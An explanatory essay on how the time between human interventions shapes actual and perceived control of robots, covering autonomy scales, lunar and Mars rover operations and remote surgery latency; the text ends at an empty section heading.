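# How the time between human interventions affects control of robots, in fact and in perception

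## What it means to control a robot, and which intervals matter

Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and military planners all consider time when they study how people control robots. A person who directs or supervises a robot can affect it only at certain moments. In between, the robot runs on its own, and after a certain point it is too late to change what it does. These intervals last a fraction of a second when a surgeon operates through a remote manipulator, and about a day when a team on Earth commands a rover on Mars. Their length helps determine whether a person controls the robot, supervises it, or has no real part in what it does.

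Suppose a robot arm sorts parts on a bench. One operator steers it with a joystick, which sends it a new position every tenth of a second. Another gives it a short instruction every minute, such as to pick up a particular part. A third sends a list of jobs each morning and reads the results the next day. Most people would say that the joystick operator controls the arm, but many would hesitate to say the same of the person who sends the daily list. The arm and the bench are the same in all three cases, and there is no obvious interval between a tenth of a second and a day at which control ends. To find one, we also need to know whether the operator can interrupt the arm between commands, and how much damage the arm could do before anyone interrupts it.

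### Direct control and supervisory control

Roboticists usually describe what a robot does as a repeating cycle. *On autonomous robots* (Bekey, 1998) gives the common definition of a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts. In the arm, sensors measure the angle of each joint, a computer calculates a correction, motors apply it, and the sensors measure the result. The innermost cycle, which holds each joint at its target angle, typically repeats hundreds of times a second or more, too fast for a person to take part. Even the operator with the joystick only sets targets, and the arm's electronics do the rest. Forms of control therefore differ in where and how often the person enters the cycle.

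Teleoperation is at one end of the range. The engineer Thomas Sheridan defined it in 1992 as "direct and continuous control" of a robot. In *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova take this to mean that human influence reaches the robot in real time. They add that every communication system has some latency, the delay between a command and its visible effect, and that even small delays can make a remotely controlled machine oscillate.

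In supervisory control, a person gives the machine goals or instructions from time to time, and the machine closes its own control loop in between. The machine needs sensors, motors and a computer, and must be able to act alone for short periods under restricted conditions. For example, an operator might program a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm grips the nut, rotates it half a turn and pulls. If it senses strong resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go, turns back and repeats the sequence. If it senses little resistance, the nut is free and the program ends. While the program runs, the operator can press a stop button or grab the control stick and take over at once.

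With that stop button, the operator can affect the arm at almost any time, even though several minutes may pass between commands. If the operator goes home and the arm has no remote connection, the same program runs until morning with nobody able to affect it. Control is limited by how often a person could command a robot, not by how often the person does.

Supervision also changes the human job. *Supervisory Control Systems*, a 1983 US National Research Council chapter, describes operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". They occasionally adjust settings and serve as a backup when something fails. Their important contributions come rarely and at unpredictable times, which makes it harder for them to respond quickly.

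### In, on and out of the loop

A common vocabulary for these arrangements comes from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint publication with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, divides robotic weapons into three categories:

- in the loop: the weapon attacks a target only when a person commands it to
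- on the loop: the weapon chooses its targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it
- out of the loop: the weapon chooses its targets and fires with no human involvement at all.

The same terms apply to robots in general. A person is in the loop if the robot does not take an action until someone commands or approves it. A person is on the loop if the robot acts by itself while someone watches and can stop or override it. Everyone is out of the loop if nobody commands the action and nobody can stop it. Psychologists use "out of the loop" more broadly, to include people who have lost track of what a machine is doing. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) count even supervising and monitoring as forms of out-of-the-loop performance.

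When the human does nothing, a robot with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. Lack of time therefore causes different failures in the two cases. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, sends its operator a recommended response a split second after it detects a threat, and the operator must decide almost instantly whether to fire. If the operator hesitates, the interceptor stays on its launcher and the rocket keeps coming, whereas a weapon with a human on the loop would fire.

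Human Rights Watch applies the term "fully autonomous weapon" to out-of-the-loop weapons and also to human-on-the-loop weapons that are effectively out of the loop "because the supervision is so limited". It does not specify a number of seconds or what kind of limit counts. A supervisor might have too little information, authority or time.

The Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), a US gun that destroys incoming munitions, may give its operator too little time for meaningful control. According to a US Army publication quoted by Human Rights Watch, a human operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. Peter W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare, says instead that the operator has only a veto and must use it within half a second, "with few willing to challenge" the machine's judgement. On his account, the operator is barely on the loop. Human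 Rights Watch classes C-RAM as automatic, a step short of full autonomy, but shares the doubts about its supervision.

The US Defense Department draws the boundary differently from Human Rights Watch. Its directive on such weapons also applies the term "autonomous weapon system" to human-supervised weapons, however good the supervision (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

Engineers have tied the same three terms more directly to time. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) recommend keeping a human in the loop for separate decisions that are far apart in time, such as planning a trajectory. They consider a human on the loop appropriate where a human may not decide fast enough and not every decision needs approval. Out-of-the-loop operation may suit robots that cannot communicate regularly with an operator.

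The advice about humans on the loop is sound for some fast systems and risky for others. A person can't approve fifty steering corrections a second, but may have ten seconds to notice that a vehicle is drifting towards a fence, which is enough time for a veto. If a single decision can cause harm within half a second, a person too slow to approve it is probably too slow to veto it as well.

### Time in the scales of autonomy

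Definitions of autonomy have long referred to time. In his textbook *Autonomous Robots* (2005), Bekey described autonomous systems as capable of operating in the real world without any form of external control "for extended periods of time". In the *Autonomy* chapter of their survey of human-robot interaction, Goodrich and Schultz take a related measure from earlier research, neglect tolerance, which is how long people can neglect a robot. The closely related term neglect time means how long people can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

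The best-known scale goes back to a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). It has ten levels. In the version that Goodrich and Schultz give, they run roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no assistance and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
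4. The computer suggests a single action.
5. The computer carries out that action if the human approves.
6. The computer allows the human a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out.
7. The computer acts and then necessarily informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

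For any given action, a human is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upwards. Only level 6 depends on a length of time, and its wording has changed. In the 1978 version, the computer chooses an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in 2000, giving the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" (reproduced in Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*).

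Under the 1978 wording, a system is at level 6 only if it leaves enough time for a veto to work. The 2000 wording sets no minimum, so half a second qualifies as well as an hour. C-RAM, as Singer describes it, fits the 2000 wording but not the 1978 one. As the time for a veto approaches zero, level 6 becomes level 7, because the person learns of the action too late to stop it.

Another criticism of the scale, which Goodrich and Schultz attribute to Miller and Parasuraman, is that its levels make most sense when applied to each part of a task separately. The robot arm might be at level 10 for holding its joints steady and at level 5 for choosing which part to pick up. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, find that researchers in the field have mostly reduced autonomy to a single scale of human involvement, and consider this too narrow. Shneiderman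 calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" and proposes separate dimensions for automation and human control, so that designers can aim for a high level of both.

Time is one reason to think that a robot can be highly automated while people keep control of it. An arm that sorts parts all day without instructions is highly automated. If it also moves slowly, announces each action well in advance and stops when anyone presses a button, the people around it keep a great deal of control. Doubling its speed would cut the time available to stop it without changing its level of automation.

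### The intervention gap and the intervention window

These examples involve two kinds of interval. An intervention gap is a period during which a human cannot affect what the robot does. It may arise because signals take time to travel, a radio link is down, nobody is on duty, or the designers provided no way to interrupt. An intervention window is the time between the first sign that something needs correcting and the moment when it is too late to correct it. Its length depends on how fast the robot moves, what surrounds it, and how early the problem becomes visible.

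Shortening either interval can blur the line between control and supervision, but the effects are opposite. Shortening the gap makes an intermittently commanded robot look like a directly controlled one. If the operator's instructions to the sorting arm go from one a minute to one a second to ten a second, the arm still runs alone between them, but less and less can happen in that time. Digital teleoperation is always intermittent in this sense, since the controls send separate messages. People call it continuous because the gaps are too short to matter for the task.

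A nominally supervised robot becomes uncontrolled when its supervisor has too little time to intervene. If the time available for pressing the stop button falls from a minute to half a second, at some point the button stops being useful, even though the supervisor's equipment and job description stay the same.

Two simple comparisons help to tell these situations apart, but neither is an engineering or legal standard.

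The first comparison is between the intervention gap and the time to harm, which is how quickly a situation can go from acceptable to harmful if nobody corrects the robot. If the gap is shorter, a human has a chance to act before the harm occurs. If the gap is longer, something other than human intervention has to prevent the harm, such as the robot's own sensors or careful planning beforehand.

The second compares the intervention window with human response time, which is the time a person needs to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus the time the command takes to reach the robot and take effect. Suppose the sorting arm has picked up the wrong part and will drop it into a crusher in four seconds. An attentive operator might take one second to notice, one to understand, half a second to decide and half a second to press the button, and the arm might need another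 half second to stop. The total is 3.5 seconds, so the operator succeeds with half a second to spare. If the operator was looking at another machine and notices one second later, the part drops before the arm can stop.

A robot can pass the first comparison and fail the second, as the arm does here with the distracted operator. The link to the arm was open throughout, so there was no significant gap, but the operator was not ready to use the link.

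The first comparison depends heavily on the robot's speed. Suppose a human correction can't reach the robot until at least 2.6 seconds after an event, which is roughly the time a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. In that time, a rover moving at 0.1 km/h covers about 7 centimetres, while a car at 100 km/h covers about 72 metres and could hit something before the correction arrives.

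Even 7 centimetres is too far if the rover is 5 centimetres from a ledge, or if the moving object is a blade inside a patient. Time to harm depends on where the robot is and what it is doing, not only on its speed limit.

The car also shows why the window is usually shorter than the time to harm. Suppose an obstacle comes into view 72 metres ahead. At a constant 100 km/h, the car would hit it in 2.6 seconds. But a car braking hard from that speed, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 48 metres to stop. Braking therefore has to begin within the first 24 metres, which the car covers in less than 0.9 seconds. In the remaining 1.7 seconds, starting to brake can reduce the force of the collision but can't prevent it.

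### Actual, felt and attributed control

Both comparisons concern actual control, meaning whether a person can intervene in time to change what the robot does. Operators also have a feeling of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own action is causing an event. Other people, such as managers, bystanders or the public, judge who is in control from what they see or hear. Actual control can differ from what operators feel and what others judge. If an operator presses the stop button just as the arm's own collision sensor halts it, the operator may feel responsible for the stop, and a colleague watching may agree, although the arm would have stopped anyway.

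*Automation Literature* (Smith and Dieterly, 1980), a review for NASA, discusses Dieterly's idea of a "perceived level of automation", which may differ between operators, supervisors, designers and management. He suggested that there may therefore be no absolute way to define automation. That seems too strong for control, since whether a stop command reached the arm in time is a fact, whatever anyone believes. But beliefs can still affect the outcome. Smith and Dieterly point out that an operator who thinks a system is unreliable, rightly or wrongly, will divide attention between it and another source of information, and will perform worse as a result. This may lengthen the operator's response time.

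Observers can attribute too much or too little control to the person operating a robot. In a Wizard of Oz arrangement, a person secretly operates a robot's movements, gestures and speech while it interacts with someone else. Goodrich and colleagues explain that the operator is usually the experimenter or a confederate. An observer who does not know about the operator will credit the robot with behaviour that a human is producing.

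*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the opposite error, which is using "human in the loop" to make AI decision systems sound safe when nobody has shown that the human has any effect. The paper accepts that the phrase has a literal meaning in robotics. In Sheridan's early diagrams of supervisory control, information flows from the robot's sensors to a person, and instructions flow back to its motors. But a way to send instructions does not guarantee that the person can send them in time. C-RAM's operator can also send instructions, but by Singer's account has half a second to do so.

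## Rovers on the Moon and Mars: commands separated by seconds, minutes or a day

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so distance alone delays communication between an operator on Earth and a rover. The round trip takes about 2.6 seconds for the Moon and about 6 to 45 minutes for Mars, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. Engineers began studying such delays in the early 1960s, using robot arms in laboratories.

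### Move and wait

In 1963, Sheridan and Ferrell, in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, described an experiment in which people used a remote arm for a simple task under delay. They had to grasp a small block while seeing the arm's response up to 3.2 seconds late. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to more complex tasks. Most operators hit on the same strategy without instruction, which he called move-and-wait:

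1. The operator looks at a picture of the arm at rest and judges how far it has to go.
2. The operator makes one movement without seeing its effect.
3. The operator holds still for a full delay, until the picture shows where the arm ended up.
4. The operator judges what remains to be done and makes the next movement.

The strategy works because the picture is wrong only while the arm is moving and for one delay after it stops. An operator who waits out that delay can base the next decision on correct information.

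The cost is time. Each wait adds the delay plus a short reaction time, so a task that needs N waits takes roughly:

time with delay = time without delay + N × (delay + reaction time)

This regularity let Ferrell predict how long a task would take under delay from measurements without any delay.

In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) tested the finding on a more capable arm, which copied the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg while watching a television screen, for a total of 360 trials. In half the trials, Black ran the videotape from one recorder to another about 26 inches away, so that the picture reached the screen 3.5 seconds late. All three students alternated between moving and waiting, and the tasks took about ten times as long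 as without the delay. By the formula, a 6-second task that needs 14 waits of 3.7 seconds each would take about 58 seconds, a similar increase. The delay slowed precise movements most, such as lining up the peg with its hole, because they needed the most waits. Waiting was itself difficult, since the students had to hold the control still and their breathing was enough to shift it.

### Why continuous correction fails

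Without a delay, Black's students made up for the flat television picture by moving the arm back and forth around the target until it looked right. They could not do this with the delay.

Suppose a gripper is 10 centimetres to the left of its target and the picture is 3 seconds late. The operator moves the gripper right at 4 centimetres a second until the picture shows it on target. The gripper gets there after 2.5 seconds, but the picture doesn't show this until 3 seconds later, when the gripper is 12 centimetres too far to the right. If the operator then reverses at the same speed, the gripper overshoots by 12 centimetres to the left, and the cycle repeats. The overshoot is the speed multiplied by the delay, so moving more slowly reduces it. An operator who moves faster when the error looks larger can make the swings grow.

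Control theory gives an exact limit for a simple version of this problem. Suppose the operator always corrects at a speed proportional to the error in the picture:

de/dt = −k · e(t − τ)

Here e is the error, τ is the delay, and k is the correction speed per unit of error. The swings die out only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With the Moon's delay of 2.6 seconds, an operator who sees an error of 10 centimetres must correct it at less than about 6 centimetres a second. With a 20-minute delay, the limit is about an eighth of a millimetre a second. Continuous steering is therefore feasible on the Moon if the operator corrects gently, but useless on Mars.

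Delay causes more trouble if the operator also feels the arm's contact forces through the control. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* explains that the late force acts on the same hand that is steering the arm, which makes the system unstable. In 1993 the German experiment ROTEX controlled a robot on the Space Shuttle from the ground with a round trip of 6 to 7 seconds, and its designers had to leave force feedback out of the control loop. *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, describes the experiment and traces supervisory control to this line of research. Engineers introduced supervisory control in the 1960s to cope with delay. If the robot controls its own movements using its sensors, its small corrections don't depend on the operator's late picture.

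### Driving on the Moon

A vehicle adds a difficulty, because it may keep rolling while the driver waits. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, described this problem for a lunar vehicle. The driver sees where the vehicle was 1.3 seconds ago, and a command sent now takes effect 1.3 seconds from now. To steer well, the driver has to remember the commands of the last 2.6 seconds, whose effects are not yet visible, and work out where the vehicle will be when the next command arrives. This is easy at very low speed, since the vehicle hardly moves during the delay, and gets harder at higher speeds and on rough ground.

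Soviet crews on Earth drove Lunokhod 1, which landed on the Moon in November 1970, and Lunokhod 2, which followed in January 1973. A crew had five members, including a driver, a navigator and an operator who kept the rover's antenna pointing at Earth. The rovers could reach about 2 km/h. The driver worked from still pictures, which arrived roughly 3 to 20 seconds apart, rather than moving video.

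The time between pictures could matter more than the signal delay. If a rock came into view just after the camera had taken a picture, and the next picture was 20 seconds away, nearly 23 seconds would pass before any correction could take effect. A rover moving at 1 km/h would travel more than 6 metres in that time. With 3 seconds between pictures, it would travel about 1.6 metres. The crew could send a stop command at any moment, so the intervention gap was short, but waiting for the next picture lengthened their response time. As a backup, sensors on the rover stopped it if it tilted too far. Lunokhod 1 covered about 10 kilometres in this way, and Lunokhod 2 almost four times as much.

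NASA has returned to the problem for its planned Artemis missions, in which a rover would sometimes carry astronauts and sometimes drive under remote control. Litaker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, had operators drive a simulated rover near the Moon's south pole. The delays were longer than the signal's travel time because the communication network adds its own. The last column below follows from the other two:

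| Delay | Average speed | Distance covered during one delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.24 km/h | 0 m |
| 4 s | 2.56 km/h | 2.8 m |
| 6 s | 2.03 km/h | 3.4 m |
| 8 s | 1.76 km/h | 3.9 m |

Operators slowed down as the delay grew, but not by enough to keep the distance in the last column constant. The comparison is rough because the two longer delays come from a later study with more training and a display that predicted the rover's path.

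With a 4-second delay, many operators started and stopped much as Ferrell's operators had. Others set a constant speed with cruise control and concentrated on steering. With an 8-second delay, operators typically set the cruise control to between 1 and 1.5 km/h and planned turns about 12 seconds ahead. Letting the machine hold the speed was a small step towards supervisory control.

In the simulation, one operator driving with an 8-second delay steered too far in a crater field and got the rover stuck on a crater's rim. The operator freed it with a burst of throttle while an astronaut was 4 to 5 metres in front of it, and later called this risky. Even at the average speed for that delay, the rover would have covered this distance in 8 to 10 seconds, so an operator who saw it heading for the astronaut would have had almost no time to stop it.

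### A planning day on Mars

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the one-way time as about twenty minutes. The longer time fits the date of the drives it describes, December 2025, when Mars was almost on the far side of the Sun.

But rover teams usually send driving commands about once a day, so the time between commands is much longer than the signal delay. In the Martian afternoon, after the day's drive, the rover sends pictures and readings to spacecraft in orbit, which pass them on to Earth. While the rover sits still overnight, engineers check its condition, scientists agree on what to examine next, and drivers plan a route. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* describes drivers studying the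 terrain and marking waypoints, typically no more than about 100 metres apart. The team tests the commands and sends them through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas. The rover carries them out alone, and the team learns the result when the next pictures arrive.

A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so the rover's working day starts later and later relative to the team's. When the rover's pictures arrive too late for the team's shift, the team may plan two days of activity at once, which further increases the time between commands.

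Even if a team on Earth could respond instantly to each picture, it could not steer the rover around rocks, because the signals take too long to travel. At 4 centimetres a second, close to Perseverance's top speed, the rover would travel 48 metres during a 20-minute (1,200-second) round trip, so it would reach a rock 10 metres ahead long before a correction could take effect.

Real drives are somewhat slower. Perseverance drove 246 metres on 10 December 2025, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence just drove NASA's robotic rover on Mars*. The drive took two and a half hours, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so the average speed was about 2.7 centimetres a second. At that speed, the rover would cover about 33 metres in 20 minutes and about 66 metres in the 40 minutes a signal took to make the round trip that month.

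The rover therefore has to avoid rocks by itself. People choose the destination, the waypoints and any areas to keep out of, and the onboard navigation software plans the path between waypoints. It builds a map of the ground ahead from pairs of camera images, checks possible paths for rocks, steep slopes and drops, and picks one that looks safe. Perseverance can do this while driving, whereas earlier rovers had to stop to compute. If the software finds no safe path, the rover stops and waits for people to solve the problem. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported in 2023 that this software had evaluated the path for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year.

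### Drives planned by AI

AI also took over part of the planning on Earth when JPL used Anthropic's model Claude to place the waypoints for Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the AI worked from the same images and data that human planners use. Engineers then tested the commands in a simulation and adjusted them slightly before sending them, according to Particle's news summary *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude*.

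The headline of ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days* is misleading. An AI wrote the driving instructions instead of people, but engineers had approved both routes. Nobody on Earth could steer the rover around a rock during the drives, which is also true of drives that people plan.

Particle also reports that the AI cut route-planning time roughly in half. This could free the team for other work or let it plan longer drives. It would shorten the time between interventions only if the team also sent commands more often.

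### Why a rover can wait a day

A gap of a day between commands is acceptable on Mars because little happens there that the rover can't deal with by stopping. Rocks in yesterday's pictures are in the same place today, so a plan made from those pictures remains useful. ESA's *Robot-User Interfacing* recommends full programming in advance for repeated work in a well-known, unchanging environment, and teleoperation where the unpredictable calls for continuous human judgement. Mars fits neither description neatly, because much of the ground is unfamiliar but hardly changes.

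Low speed helps too. A rover moving at 4 centimetres a second can stop almost at once, so its cameras need to find hazards only a short way ahead. A stationary rover is also usually safe, because there is no traffic behind it and nobody in its way, though the team loses a day's driving if it halts unnecessarily. A robot's neglect time therefore depends on where it operates as well as on the robot itself.

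Unlike a rover on the surface, a spacecraft landing on Mars can't stop and wait for commands. When Perseverance landed in February 2021, its descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, and its signals took more than eleven to reach Earth. By the time the team learned that the descent had begun, the rover was already on the ground. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals, one of whom described a mission with the same problem. Its signals took an hour or more and its operations lasted only minutes, so the spacecraft had to do everything by itself.

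Driving slowly does not protect a rover from a hazard that neither people nor software recognize. In 2009 the rover Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand, and its team never managed to free it. The team had plenty of time to think afterwards, but they learned that a correction was needed too late to make it.

### Feeling present on Mars

Rover scientists often talk as if they were on Mars themselves. William Clancey and Janet Vertesi both spent long periods with the teams of Spirit and its twin, Opportunity. In *Working on Mars* (2012), Clancey found that scientists imagined themselves in the landscape and spoke of the rover's work as their own. He argued that the scientists were the explorers and the rovers their instruments. In *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015), Vertesi described team members who used their bodies to work out what a rover could see or reach, for example by holding out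 an arm in place of the robot's.

Engineers have usually expected a sense of presence to require much richer contact than the rover scientists had. Sheridan defines telepresence as an ideal in which operators receive enough information, in a natural enough form, to feel physically present at the remote site. He considers vision, touch and force essential to it. The rover scientists worked from still pictures that were hours old, and they had no sense of touch.

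The scientists' way of talking does not show that they felt they were making the wheels turn. Psychologists call this feeling a sense of agency and study it in laboratory experiments with far shorter delays. Clancey and Vertesi observed speech, gesture and teamwork, but did not measure this feeling. In their accounts, the scientists decided together what should happen and recognized the result as theirs, which is probably closer to how an architect feels about a building.

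This is partly right about control. The team decides where the rover goes and what it studies, and can change those decisions every day, but it has no control over what the rover does in the hours between commands, however present its members feel.

Designers sometimes give people a role partly for the sake of such feelings. One professional interviewed by Smith and colleagues had kept astronauts involved in a system that did not need them, "so that they felt involved in the mission". Another interviewee's company let people abort its system's operations to increase trust in the system, although aborting at the wrong time could put the mission at greater risk.

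## Remote surgery: control through a delay of a fraction of a second

In remote surgery, a surgeon sits at a console with a screen and handles, and robot arms in another city or on another continent repeat the surgeon's hand movements inside the patient. The delay between a hand movement and its visible effect is usually at most 200 milliseconds (ms), or a fifth of a second, which is less than a tenth of the delay to the Moon. At these delays, many surgeons feel as if they were holding the instruments themselves.

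### New York to Strasbourg, 2001

In September 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy et al., 2002) describes it as the world's first long-distance operation on a human. The robot, ZEUS, had two arms for instruments and a third for the camera. The signals travelled more than 14,000 km there and back through optical fibre, and the surgeons saw the effect of each hand movement after 155 ms. Light covers roughly 200,000 km a second in fibre, so the distance alone accounts for at least 70 ms. Compressing and decompressing the video took much of the rest.

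The surgeons in New York did only part of the operation, cutting the gallbladder free. A team in Strasbourg set up the robot, held tissue out of the way, clipped the vessels and took the gallbladder out. The two teams coordinated by phone whenever they sealed tissue with electric current. The remote part took 54 minutes, including about 10 minutes for changing instruments, and there were no complications.

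Marescaux told Science News, in *Oceans apart, but surgery succeeds*, that he could not see any delay between his order and the robot's response. All three surgeons in New York rated the operation 10 out of 10 for perceived safety. These ratings reflect their impressions, and a delay that a surgeon doesn't notice might still make the work less precise.

### Raising the delay step by step

Simulators let researchers measure effects of delay that surgeons may not notice. For *Impact of delay on telesurgical performance* (2016), Perez, Xu and colleagues recruited 37 surgeons at robotics congresses. Each surgeon did a set of four exercises three times, first without a delay and then twice with a delay of 100 to 1,000 ms, depending on the group. On the last attempt, the exercises took 156 seconds at 100 ms and 311 seconds at 500 ms. At delays of 300 ms or more, surgeons were measurably slower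 than on their first attempt, and at 500 ms or more they also made more errors. Few could finish the exercises above 700 ms.

The first attempt, without any delay, took 207 seconds on average. The surgeons with a 100 ms delay were faster, presumably because they had practised. That would have masked part of the delay's effect, so delays below 300 ms may have slowed the surgeons too.

People's own judgements follow a similar pattern. In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014), sixteen medical students cut tissue and drove needles on a simulator without knowing the length of the delay. All judged delays of up to 300 ms safe. Between 66% and 75% accepted 400 to 500 ms, and fewer than 20% accepted 800 ms or more.

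Targets stayed still in most early experiments, whereas organs move with breathing and heartbeat. For *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues therefore put their tasks on a platform that moved from side to side 12 times a minute, about as often as a resting person breathes. Their 34 participants ranged from medical students to senior surgeons. The hardest task, passing rings from one hand to the other and placing them on rods, took 41 seconds without a delay, 47 at 70 ms, 51 at 100 ms and 59 at 150 ms.

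If the platform moved 1 cm to either side of its centre, its top speed was about 1.3 cm a second. With a delay of 150 ms, the picture would show the target up to 2 mm from its real position. Faults such as dropped rings rose steeply only between 200 and 300 ms, and Nankaku and colleagues suggest participants may have avoided errors by working more slowly. They recommend a limit of 100 ms. At that delay, surgeons with robotic experience were about as fast as people with no surgical experience were without a delay.

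In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, Ichihara and Miura (2025) looked for the delay at which operators notice the problem. Students stitched a simulated bowel at delays of 0 to 300 ms while sensors on their heads measured blood flow in a brain region that helps coordinate hand and eye. As the delay rose from 0 to 100 ms, the stitches landed further from their targets, but activity in the part of this region linked to the right hand did not change significantly. That activity fell at delays above 150 ms. At 200 and 300 ms, many students began to alternate between moving and waiting, as Ferrell's operators had, and their accuracy stopped getting worse.

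Ichihara and Miura conclude that at short delays operators lose precision without realizing it, and that they compensate once the delay becomes obvious. If so, a slightly longer delay could be safer than one that nobody notices. But they used blood flow to infer what the students noticed, and their analysis covered only seven people, none of them surgeons.

### Operations on patients

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), reports the first randomised trial of remote surgery. The trial enrolled 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals who needed a prostate or part of a kidney removed. Half were assigned to robotic surgery controlled from a console 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and the rest to robotic surgery controlled from a console on site. Nine withdrew, leaving 32 remote and 31 local operations.

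All 32 remote operations met the criteria for success, one of which was that nobody on site had to take over. One local operation counted as a failure because equipment crushed a cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia. Blood loss, complications and early recovery were similar in the two groups.

The trial was so small that even if remote operations failed 9% of the time, a run of 32 without a failure would happen about once in 20 trials. Wang and colleagues aimed only to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points in the success rate. The surgical teams also judged for themselves whether each operation had succeeded, and they knew which ones were remote.

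Signals in this trial took an average of 20 to 48 ms to travel both ways, depending on the route, not counting delays from the robot and video equipment. A table in *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* gives a total delay of 171 ms for an earlier series with the same model of robot over 3,000 km, so surgeons in this trial probably worked with delays much longer than 20 to 48 ms. Published latencies are often hard to compare because some include equipment delays and others cover only the network.

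Other comparisons are scarce. *Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery*, a review of research up to August 2025, found only one, which compared 80 remote operations on pelvic fractures with 80 local ones. Complications were similar, and the remote group lost less blood (20 mL versus 50 mL). The patients were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

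Surgeons now operate between continents more often:

- Sun Yat-sen University reports the removal of a prostate in Beijing by a surgeon in Hamburg, with an average delay of 125 ms.
- *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes operations between Asia and the Middle East. In four of them, the signals travelled 28,000 km there and back and the delay averaged 164 ms. The local surgeon never had to take over.
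- On 20 November 2026, a patient in Athens had a successful operation controlled from Wuhan, more than 8,000 km away, according to Li (2026), in *医生在武汉、患者在雅典，跨洲际隔空手术取得成功*.

These cases show that such operations are possible, but without comparison groups they can't show how often remote surgery goes wrong.

A remote surgeon can lose the ability to intervene even when the delay is short. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* describes five operations with a delay of about 12 ms. During the first, a cable came loose and the surgeon at the bedside had to take over, so the remote surgeon could not intervene for the rest of the operation.

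A short delay also doesn't guarantee that surgeons feel fully in control. A Belgian surgeon who removed a uterus from 20 km away, with a 20 ms delay, reported a slightly reduced sense of control, according to *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology*. The Deccan Herald article *What if the internet connection breaks?* reports that a surgeon in Wuhan felt physically present at the surgical site while operating on a patient in Hyderabad, with a reported delay of under 100 ms. These are only two people's impressions, but they suggest that the sense of control depends on more than delay.

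### What the robot does between hand and tissue

The console measures the positions of the surgeon's hands and sends them to the robot, whose motors move the instruments to match. The console that Nankaku and colleagues used sent 1,000 commands a second. With the 155 ms delay of the 2001 operation, a console like this would send about 155 commands before the surgeon saw the effect of the first. Control is still intermittent, but the delay in the picture matters far more than the one-millisecond gaps between commands.

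The robot also filters out the tremor of the surgeon's hands and can scale movements down before carrying them out. At a scale of five to one, a hand moving at 5 cm a second moves the instrument at 1 cm a second. Scaling also limits the harm from delay, because in 155 ms the instrument travels about 1.6 mm instead of 7.8 mm.

Commands and video can have very different delays. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* mentions a remote test over 300 km on artificial tissue in which commands took 18 ms to arrive but the video took 350 ms. The surgeon could have stopped the robot almost immediately after deciding to, but if a vessel had started to bleed, they would have seen it about a third of a second late.

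When the link fails, a robot can hold its instruments still until commands resume. Waiting this way is riskier in a body than on Mars, since organs keep moving against the instrument and a cut vessel keeps bleeding. Wang and colleagues therefore put a second console in the patient's operating room so that a local surgeon could take over quickly. The remote surgeon may then be unable to intervene for a long time, but the local surgeon still can.

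### Robots that limit the surgeon's control

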